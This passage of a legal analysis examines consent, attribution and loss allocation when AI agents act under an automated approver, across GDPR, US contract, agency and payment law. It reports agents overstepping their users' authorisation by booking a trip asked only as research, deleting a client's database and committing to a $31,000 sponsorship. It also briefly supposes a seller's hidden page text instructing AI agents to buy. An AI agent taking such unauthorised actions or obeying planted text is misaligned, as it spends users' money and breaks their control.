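European data protection law defines consent much more strictly. Planet49, a German company, ran an online prize draw with a pre-ticked box that allowed it to store cookies, small files that track browsing, for advertising. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving the box ticked was not consent. A website cannot tell whether someone who left the box ticked agreed or never read it.

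The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a "clear affirmative action" for consent, and its preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. A user who sees a notice about auto mode and keeps typing has not taken such an action. The typing shows that they want to continue their work, which they would want in either mode.

The GDPR does not always require consent. A company can often process personal data because it needs the data to perform a contract or has a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not override. The GDPR also does not regulate a user's agreement to delegate as such. *Planet49* is therefore persuasive on what inaction means, but it would not directly invalidate an approver that is on by default.

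Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to ensure that only the data needed for each purpose is processed by default. In particular, the default must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly because it had set children's accounts to public by default.

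An agent that published a file of customer records would raise this problem, and the approver's permission would be a poor substitute for intervention by the customers themselves. But Article 25 binds controllers, and the GDPR only encourages software makers to build products that help controllers comply. If the freelancer's client were in the EU, it would usually be the controller of its own order records and might have to insist on a stricter setting, even though it had never heard of auto mode.

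Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to obtain express consent to any payment beyond the price of the main purchase. If the trader infers consent from a default that the consumer had to reject to avoid paying, the consumer can claim the extra payment back. If the travel site in the second case had added insurance through a pre-ticked box, and the agent had left it ticked, the consumer could recover the cost of the insurance from the site. Article 22 would not cover the trip itself, because that is the main purchase.

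Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for the approver's computing use on the day it announced the new default, so subscribers on most individual plans pay nothing extra for the approver. If it had kept charging, European subscribers might have been able to argue that they were paying for an extra they had never expressly accepted.

The nearest European equivalent to section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It prohibits traders from omitting information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. A vendor that switched on an approver without mentioning its limits could violate the directive.

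The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, aimed at manipulative design and subscription traps, among other things. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the act becomes law, so it does not govern the defaults that vendors introduced this year.

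### Does it help the vendor that the default is safer?

Joshua Wright, the only commissioner to vote against the Apple settlement, made an early version of the vendor's best argument. He said the FTC had not adequately weighed the costs and benefits of Apple's design. Apple's choices about the window "improve some consumers' experiences", he wrote in remarks quoted by The Hill's *FTC Republican*. Most customers presumably liked not having to retype a password, and the agency had focused on the minority who suffered.

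Anthropic can make a stronger claim than Apple could, because it can point to safety as well as convenience. In the tester study, its approver stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. If that result holds even roughly for inattentive users, returning to manual prompts would expose many of them to more harm. An unfairness case that ignored this would probably fail on the third part of the test.

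However, a vendor can use an approver and still ask people whether they want it. The relevant comparison is between switching the approver on with a notice and switching it on after asking. Asking would take each user a few seconds, once. Anthropic already asks users before they first bypass all permission checks. The Amazon judge's point about easy purchasing applies here too, since asking would preserve the approver's benefits.

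A single question would not guarantee informed consent. People who click through permission prompts would probably click through this one too, and some might choose a less safe option. But asking would still give the vendor evidence of a choice and give careful users a clear chance to decline.

The change could hurt careful users most, because Anthropic judged safety by comparison with "an average user clicking through prompts". A default can reduce harm overall and still raise the risk for someone who used to read each command.

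The default also changes whose mistake causes the harm. Under manual approval, a user who accepts a dangerous command has at least had a chance to stop it. With the approver on, the vendor's program makes that decision, and the user gives up the chance to refuse without any promise of compensation in return. Even if the total risk falls, users can reasonably expect clear notice that some of the remaining risk now depends on the vendor's software.

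A legislature can make a protective default binding, as Congress did in US pension law. Many employers enrol workers in a retirement plan automatically and invest the money in a default fund. Under a 2006 statute, a worker who makes no choice is treated as having exercised control over that investment, which limits the employer's liability if the fund loses money. For this to apply, the worker must generally receive written notice 30 days in advance and again every year, and must be free to move the money. Those who run the plan remain responsible for choosing and monitoring the default fund with care.

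That is probably the most favourable legal model for a default-on approver. Silence counts as a choice there only because Congress said so, and only with repeated notice and a continuing duty of care. Anthropic announced its change one week before it took effect, and no statute treats its users' silence as a choice.

### Was the notice good enough?

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The proposal also describes in general terms what counts as adequate disclosure, though it isn't about permission settings. A disclaimer buried in terms of service would not be enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The more a disclosure conflicts with what consumers reasonably expect, the more prominent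 and persistent it would have to be.

Anthropic disclosed the change openly, in a long announcement and a notice in the product. But the terminal notice is a line shown only once, which makes it less persistent than the card in VS Code, and users of either must follow a link to read the safety warning. For someone used to being asked before every command, a program that stops asking behaves very differently from what they expect.

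A deception claim still looks weak. Anthropic's main statement, that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests, is accurate. Its advice to review high-stakes changes personally came at the end of the August announcement, so users who saw only the terminal notice would miss it. That omission might mislead some users, but the FTC would have to show that it was likely to mislead reasonable ones.

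Whether the FTC could prove unfairness depends largely on who the user is. It could establish substantial injury without much difficulty by adding up losses across all users. It would find it harder to show that programmers could not reasonably have avoided the loss, because a programmer who reads the notice can leave auto mode with one keystroke, and many programmers know what unchecked commands can do.

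Someone using a Claude app to plan a holiday is less likely to understand that a changed setting could lead to a non-refundable booking. If the app told them little about the change, they would be in a similar position to the Apple parents. An unfairness claim is therefore most plausible when ordinary consumers lose money after a brief or unclear notice.

The same notice could thus satisfy section 5 for many developers and still fall short of consent under the GDPR. The American test is whether the user could reasonably have avoided the harm, and an easily found switch is strong evidence that they could. Consent under the GDPR requires the user to do something to show agreement. Under either law, silence at most supports a general delegation and does not show that the user approved the deletion of a live database.

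### Why businesses get less protection

The freelance developer could rely on few of these rules. The EU directives on consumer rights and unfair practices protect only individuals acting outside their trade or profession, and the developer was at work. The GDPR protects people's personal data whether or not they are at work, but it does not protect a company's stock lists or source code.

Lawmakers generally assume that businesses can read terms, negotiate and buy insurance. That is a fair assumption for a large company whose administrator sets the starting mode for everyone. It is much less fair for a freelancer on a $20 subscription, who gets the same notice as a hobbyist and has no more power to bargain.

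US law protects small businesses somewhat more. The FTC treats them as consumers under section 5, and a federal court in Illinois accepted that reading in 2008. State consumer laws vary. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers only purchases for personal, family or household use, while the Texas equivalent also covers businesses with assets below $25 million.

Even where section 5 applies, only the FTC can sue under it, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, closed the route the agency had used to obtain refunds from Amazon. The agency can still seek money after an administrative case, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be difficult against a vendor that published its test results. The FTC has other routes when a company breaks a specific rule or statute, such as the one on subscriptions.

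The client that lost $200,000 is in an even weaker position, because it never saw the notice and could not have switched auto mode off. The developer's silence did not count as the client's consent, even if it counted as the developer's own. To recover its loss, the client would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on general liability law.

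## Is the user bound by what the approver agreed to?

Under US law, the consumer whose agent booked a $1,500 trip would probably lose a dispute with the travel site over whether they agreed to buy it. Contract law generally judges agreement by what a person's conduct would mean to a reasonable outsider, and an order placed from the consumer's own browser, in their name and with their card, looks like an order from the consumer.

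The consumer could still argue that the order was a mistake, or that the agent resembles a human assistant who went beyond instructions. Both arguments are weak against a seller that had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

Businesses made contracts by computer long before AI agents existed. In 1972 a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. The judges reasoned that a computer follows the directions people give it, so the company was responsible for the result.

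The same approach underlies the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. The definition covers a simple ordering script as well as an AI agent. An approver is software, so its check does not count as review by an individual. If a user accepts a permission prompt for a purchase, a person has reviewed the buyer's side of the deal, but no person has reviewed it if the approver answers the prompt instead.

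Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. The consumer therefore cannot get out of the booking merely by proving that nobody looked at it.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any manner, for example by showing that the order came through a secure login. In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws counted the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's acts, because it regarded such a program as a tool with no will of its own. It wanted to prevent anyone from attributing a record to the machine instead of the person who operates or programs it. With an automated approver, those are different people, since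 the user operates it and the vendor programs it.

Even when an order is attributed to the consumer, the record's effect under Section 9 depends on the circumstances and on other law, so the consumer may still be able to cancel the order for mistake.

UETA's drafters expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. A user who argues that UETA was written for simpler software therefore has little support in its drafting history.

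The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act leaves attribution to state law.

### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with another party's electronic agent if that program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. For example, a buyer might type 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. On learning of the error, the buyer must promptly notify the seller and take reasonable steps to return anything received, and must not have used or benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this right through their terms.

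The consumer with the unwanted trip has trouble meeting these conditions. The individual must have made the error, and here the agent made it. The consumer could reply that if the law treats the agent's purchases as theirs, it should treat the agent's errors as theirs too. That argument seems fair, but travel sites normally show a summary before payment, and the agent clicked through it. Section 10 would help the consumer more on a site where one click completes the purchase.

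Under UETA, the ordinary law of mistake covers other errors. US courts can cancel a contract when one side was mistaken about a basic assumption and the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. They can also cancel it if the mistake would make enforcement unconscionable. But they won't cancel it for someone who took the risk of the mistake. The travel site did not know that the consumer only wanted to see options, and $1,500 is an ordinary price for a trip. A court could also find that someone who gives an agent access to a saved card takes the risk that it will buy something.

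### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Unlike a person, a program cannot know, in the ordinary sense, that the other side has made a mistake. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made entirely by software.

Quoine ran a trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that one of its directors had largely designed. When the program lacked market data, it used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the platform's own price feed, and most of the usual orders disappeared. Quoine's software then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

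Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 and had not foreseen these events, so the majority held Quoine to the trades. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

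The majority's method suits software that does exactly what its programmer specified, as the judges emphasised both programs did. A language model may choose a purchase that neither its developers nor its user had considered. If an agent, while its user was asleep, bought a $15,000 fare that an airline had mistakenly priced at $15, the airline would want to know what the buyer's side knew. Neither the user nor the vendor's engineers would have known about the fare, but the approver might have recorded that the price looked like an error. Courts treat a human agent's knowledge as the client's in many circumstances, but it's unclear whether they would treat an approver's notes the same way, a question Lord Mance's test would avoid.

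Neither approach rescues the consumer, because the travel seller neither knew of a mistake nor had reason to suspect one.

### Newer rules for automated contracts

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template that binds no one until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This wording identifies the user as that person more clearly than UETA's does, because it does not mention who programmed the system.

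Under Article 8, the other side may not rely on an action if the person it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew or should have known that that person did not expect it. The consumer might meet the first condition, having asked only for research, although a seller could reply that agents often overreach. The second condition is not met because the booking looked normal, so Article 8 does not stop the seller from relying on it.

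Article 8 would matter more if agents told sellers what their users had authorised. If an agent's messages stated that it was only comparing prices, and the site's own agent then closed a sale, the seller would find it much harder to rely on that sale. Many agents browse as if they were the user, so the seller gets no such warning.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has proposed model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules also attribute an assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it, but they include protections to make this fairer. Consumer rights still apply when an assistant makes the purchase, and traders may not manipulate the assistant. Its supplier must let the consumer adjust how the assistant decides and switch it off, and must disclose conflicts of interest.

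Even with those rights intact, a European consumer might still be bound by this booking. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but this right doesn't cover package holidays, most passenger transport or hotel stays booked for specific dates.

### Why software is not an agent in the legal sense

Agency law would be more favorable to the consumer. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control, as when an employee buys supplies for a company. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the agent's actions bind the principal only in certain circumstances.

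An agent can bind a principal through actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. Someone sent to look at cars has no actual authority to buy one. An agent can also bind a principal through apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to believe that the agent has permission. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager may be bound by orders it had privately forbidden. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission. The principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards, normally with knowledge of the important facts.

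If none of these applies, the principal is not bound, and the outsider can usually sue the agent for wrongly claiming authority. That remedy fails when the agent is a program, because software owns nothing to pay with. Software also cannot agree to serve anyone or owe loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore classes programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's position is the same as with any other tool.

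Whether the law treats the software as an agent or a tool can decide who bears the loss. If a human assistant bought a trip against instructions, the consumer could deny actual authority, and the seller would have to prove apparent authority or ratification. If the software is only a tool, the seller can treat the order as the consumer's own. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) for applying agency principles to software, partly because doing so would limit users' liability.

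For online purchases, the difference may be smaller than it looks. A consumer who saves a card in a browser and lets an agent use it has given the agent everything a seller normally sees from a buyer. A court could find apparent authority on that basis, or simply hold that the seller was entitled to treat the order as the consumer's own.

### The Davos sponsorship

Negotiated deals test these doctrines better than checkout purchases do. The *New York Times* reported one in March 2026, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses it to study responsibility for agents' actions. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent worked overnight, approaching people with links to the forum and bargaining with one of them, a businessman from Switzerland. By the time Heyneman woke, it had promised 24,000 Swiss francs,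 about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

No court ruled on the dispute, and Swiss law might have governed it. Under UETA's approach, Heyneman would start from a weak position, because the promise came from a program he was using to deal with people at Davos. Under agency law he would have a decent defence. He had asked for access to the event, which might include a modest fee, but a $31,000 sponsorship is a different kind of commitment. The businessman would then need to show that Heyneman himself had done something to suggest the agent could spend that much. Heyneman's later payment doesn't look like ratification either, since he had refused the original price and paid a much smaller sum to attend.

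Yao notes that the scope of the authorisation "can then point both ways", because a user may authorise broad outreach while intending only meetings. Yao would look instead at whether the user and the agent had planned the sponsorship together, or whether the agent chose that route without presenting it to the user. The main evidence would be the log of their exchanges. This test is better suited to disputes between the user and the vendor, who may be able to obtain the log, than to disputes with an outsider who never had access to it.

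An approver might have blocked the promise, but its approval could not have given the agent authority to make it. If Heyneman's instructions did not cover a sponsorship, a second program's error about what they covered would not change them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that a system permitted an agent to act, but not whether anyone with legal authority had validly granted that permission.

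### Whose instrument is the approver?

If the approver is legally a tool, courts still have to decide whose tool it is. It is arguably the user's, because it works on the user's task, in the user's session and for the user's benefit, and the user can switch it off and add restrictions. The seller has no dealings with the vendor and probably doesn't know that an approver exists, so it would be odd if the seller's rights depended on a setting the user chose in a program the seller never sees.

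The argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it has more control over the approver than the user does. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the approver's policy and made the approver the default. A user who sees a one-line notice has not chosen or instructed the approver, as a person hiring a human deputy could. On this view, the approver is like an inspector employed by the vendor, and the user should not have to answer for its mistakes.

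*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) supports part of the vendor-side argument. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for any company to deny responsibility for a program it provides to customers.

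Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to answer its own customers. By analogy, Anthropic would have trouble disowning a statement its approver made to a user. But the travel seller received no statement from Anthropic, and nobody would think Anthropic was buying the trip for itself. *Moffatt* therefore helps a user with a complaint against the approver's vendor, but doesn't release the user from the booking.

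A vendor might also be a legal agent even though its software cannot be one, because a company is a person in law. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, a job discrimination case in which a federal judge in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide it. If courts extended the idea to approvers, vendors could owe users the duties of a human agent, including the duty to stay within their authority. Vendors would strongly resist this, arguing that they supply software and have never agreed to act for each customer.

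The approver can be both part of the user's equipment and a service whose policy the vendor controls, because the two descriptions apply to different relationships. It counts as the user's equipment in a dispute with the seller, so the user is in no better position than if they had clicked "buy" by accident. The user may still have a claim against the vendor if the approver works badly, because the vendor controls its policy. That claim needs its own basis in the vendor contract or in liability law, and the user must pay the seller in the meantime.

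The approver's record could matter in that second dispute. In the university tests, Codex's reviewer approved some actions that it had rated as probably not authorised. A log entry showing both the rating and the approval would be good evidence that the user had not agreed to the purchase and that the vendor's policy allowed it anyway.

### Permission the user cannot give

Users can authorise an agent only to do things they have the right to permit. A guest can't let a friend into parts of a hotel that are closed to guests. The same problem arises online when a user wants an agent to work on a website whose owner bans agents.

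Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it.

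In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". That would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The order never took full effect because the appeals court put it on hold.

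On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the judges concluded that the user did so, because the assistant was a tool and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly, because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

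Amazon and Perplexity argued over whether the assistant acted for the user or for Perplexity, much as a user and a vendor might argue over an approver. Perplexity maintained that the software had no intent beyond what the user directed. Amazon replied that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because it acted autonomously and Perplexity's servers steered it. The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on these facts but left open whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company itself gained access. It also declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims.

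Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore warns developers that the outcome depended on how the product was built. The result might differ for an agent that runs on the vendor's own servers and contacts a shop from there, as many agents do.

The appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides the site owner's refusal. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission.

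The August ruling also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and breaching such terms can be expensive. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ, a data-collecting company, under the hacking law but later won on a claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then returned to the trial court, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent "violates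 Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

Under the reasoning that protected Perplexity, the user is the one who visits the shop, and the user also accepted the shop's terms. An approver that allows the visit cannot waive those terms. If the agent ignores them, the user may have broken a contract without knowing it, although a shop would more likely block the agent or close the account than sue a customer. The breach would not help the consumer cancel the trip either, since people generally can't escape a contract by relying on their own violation of it.

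In the database case, the client gave the freelance developer a login, and the developer passed it to the agent. The developer's contract with the client determines whether that was allowed. The approver's "allow" doesn't expand what the client permitted. If the client sues for breach of contract, a court would probably treat the deletion as if the developer had typed the command.

### The $1,500 trip

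The consumer is probably bound to the travel seller, because UETA treats the order as the consumer's act and the seller could not have known that the consumer only wanted to see options.

Different facts could change the result. If the seller had hidden text on its page telling AI agents to book at once, the seller would have caused the mistake, and a court would have good reason to cancel the sale. The consumer would also have a strong case if the agent had told the seller that it was only collecting options, or if the price was so far above normal that the seller must have realised something was wrong. If a criminal had taken over the account and used the agent, the order would not be the consumer's act.

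The consumer should object immediately. Section 10 requires prompt notice, and someone who waits a week or starts using the booking will find it harder to argue that they never wanted it. US rules may also make it easy to cancel a flight. They don't bind online travel agents, but when a customer books directly with an airline at least seven days before departure, the airline must either let them cancel within 24 hours without penalty or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment.

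The consumer may still get the money back from the card issuer, because payment law has its own test for whether a charge was authorised.

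## Who bears the loss when an agent spends money without real authorisation?

Even if the purchase contract binds the consumer, payment law may require the bank that issued the card to refund the $1,500. It also sets how much the consumer can lose, how soon they must complain, and who must prove what. Few areas of law divide a disputed loss in as much detail, so these rules are a useful model for other harms that agents cause.

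Lawmakers wrote the rules on unauthorised payments with thieves and careless relatives in mind. Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software to merchants, reported in November 2026 that the US, the EU and the UK still had no law specific to purchases by AI agents.

### US debit cards

Regulation E is a US rule that covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's account. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it (eCFR).

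eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* bases the consumer's share of the loss on how quickly they report the problem. Someone who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is lost or stolen loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, their liability has no limit for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

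Suppose a thief takes a card on Monday and the owner notices that day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner is responsible for $50 of Tuesday's payment. If the bank shows that a prompt report would have stopped Thursday's payment, the owner is also responsible for that $600. The total would then be $650, which the cap reduces to $500.

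The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. But Regulation E has a large exception for transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised to make them. The exception does not apply if the person got the device by fraud or robbery.

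Lawyers disagree about who bears the loss when a user gives an AI agent their credentials and it makes a payment they didn't authorise. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, treats the question as largely settled. It says a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible to the bank for the resulting transactions, unless the user had already withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open, even though Goodwin's answer would benefit the association's members. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that agents could dramatically increase their liability.

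Goodwin is probably right about a user who gave an agent a card so it could buy things. The $1,500 trip is a harder case because the consumer asked only for research.

The consumer would weaken their own claim by arguing that the exception doesn't cover software because it applies only to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. An unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the consumer, so if the agent is just the consumer's tool, the consumer made the payment and the bank owes nothing.

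The consumer would do better to argue that the vendor, which is an organisation, made the payment through its software. The dispute would then be whether the consumer gave the vendor the card. The consumer had saved it in their own browser for their own use, and the CFPB's comment describes someone who both hands over the means of access and grants authority to make transfers. The bank would reply that letting an agent use a browser with a saved card does both.

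If the consumer wins that argument and reports the charge promptly, they lose at most $50. They may lose nothing, since the $50 and $500 limits apply to lost or stolen cards, and this card was neither.

### US credit cards

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, with no higher tiers for late reporting. But it defines unauthorised use more narrowly. According to GovInfo's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), the person using the card must have had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The consumer never gave the agent actual authority to book, but a court could find apparent authority because the order looked normal to the seller.

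CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* has a passage that supports each side. A cardholder who gives the card to a relative or colleague is liable if that person exceeds the permission given. But if someone with no authority orders over the internet using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50, because the issuer had no way to identify who was using it. The agent ordered over the internet using only those details. The consumer would get the whole $1,500 back if the agent had no authority to buy anything, but probably nothing if it was allowed to shop and bought the wrong thing.

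An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must investigate reasonably. It can compare the charge with past purchases and ask for documents. The cardholder's original request to the agent would be the best evidence that they wanted only to see options.

Credit card users can also raise against the issuer any claim they have against the merchant, up to the amount still unpaid on that purchase. This adds little here because the travel seller did nothing wrong. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a reprint of the Goodwin alert, notes that credit cardholders can also dispute charges for goods or services they did not accept, which lets them back out of a purchase more easily than debit card users can.

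The major card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised charges on debit and credit cards. This removes the last $50 of liability, but only once the cardholder has shown that the charge was unauthorised. The consumer should also leave the trip unused, because a charge that benefits the cardholder does not count as unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a man was paid $25 a month to let someone else use his account. He could not claim unauthorised use because he had benefited.

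Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts, but the $50 cap on credit card liability also covers business cards, unless a company with ten or more employee cards has agreed to accept more liability. A freelancer whose agent overspends is therefore better off if the agent used a credit card.

### EU payment rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider, usually a bank. Consent can cover a series of payments. If a payment was unauthorised, the provider must normally refund it by the end of the next business day.

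The payer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss when someone uses a lost, stolen or misappropriated card. The payer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they broke their duty to keep their credentials safe, deliberately or through gross negligence. Gross negligence means serious carelessness, such as keeping a PIN in plain view beside the card.

When a user denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that it was authenticated and accurately recorded, as Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* sets out. Under the article's next paragraph, reproduced by Lewik, a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. The provider also needs supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence.

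In Europe the agent might not have been able to book the trip. Most online payments require strong customer authentication, which combines two independent checks, such as a password and a phone. The authentication is tied to a specific amount and payee, which the consumer would typically see in their banking app before confirming. An approver cannot confirm the payment unless the agent also controls the app. Small payments can be exempt, as can low-risk payments of up to €500.

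If the provider did not require strong authentication, a payer who did not act fraudulently bears no loss from an unauthorised payment, even if they were grossly negligent. The provider could still argue that by giving the agent access to the card, the payer consented to whatever it bought. This argument is weaker than in the US, because the directive has no general exception for people who hand over their card. If strong authentication did take place, the provider might claim that sharing the credentials with an agent was grossly negligent.

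A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules, but it is not yet law. Parliament's economic committee backed the deal with the Council, which represents the member states, in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and Parliament must still give the text a second reading. PwC Legal (2026) says the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so the current directive will probably govern agents' purchases until at least autumn 2028.

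The negotiators disagreed over what counts as authorisation, which is the point that matters for agents. The Commission proposed that providers should prove authorisation, whereas the current article refers to authentication. Parliament then wanted a payment to count as permitted only if the user intended it with full knowledge of the amount, recipient and purpose. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, criticised this approach as subjective. Under Parliament's wording, a user who told an agent to book any suitable trip would rarely have authorised the payment, because they would not have known the price or the seller. The agreed text may differ from this negotiating position. Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), which contains the companion directive, lists authorisation and authentication as separate things for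 the provider to check.

### Signed mandates and card-network schemes

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Several companies are trying to fix this by recording permission in a form that banks and merchants can check.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements in which any later change can be detected. If the user is present, they sign a cart that shows the exact items and price. If they will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy, for example by setting a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

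Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens that replace the card number and can have limits on their use. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also uses tokens and checks payments against the user's instructions. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests so shops can tell them from other bots. According to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026), both networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

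Such a scheme would make the $1,500 dispute much simpler. A consumer who wanted only to see options would have signed no mandate to buy, so the agent would have had nothing to show the seller. If the consumer had signed one for a weekend trip under $2,000, the purchase would be authorised, even if they disliked the flight times or the hotel. A mandate states the limits before the agent starts, whereas an approver has to infer permission from loosely worded instructions. But people may sign mandates as carelessly as they click through permission prompts, and a broad mandate is strong evidence against the person who signed it. An agent that uses a card saved in the browser, as in the invented case, leaves no signed record of what the consumer authorised.

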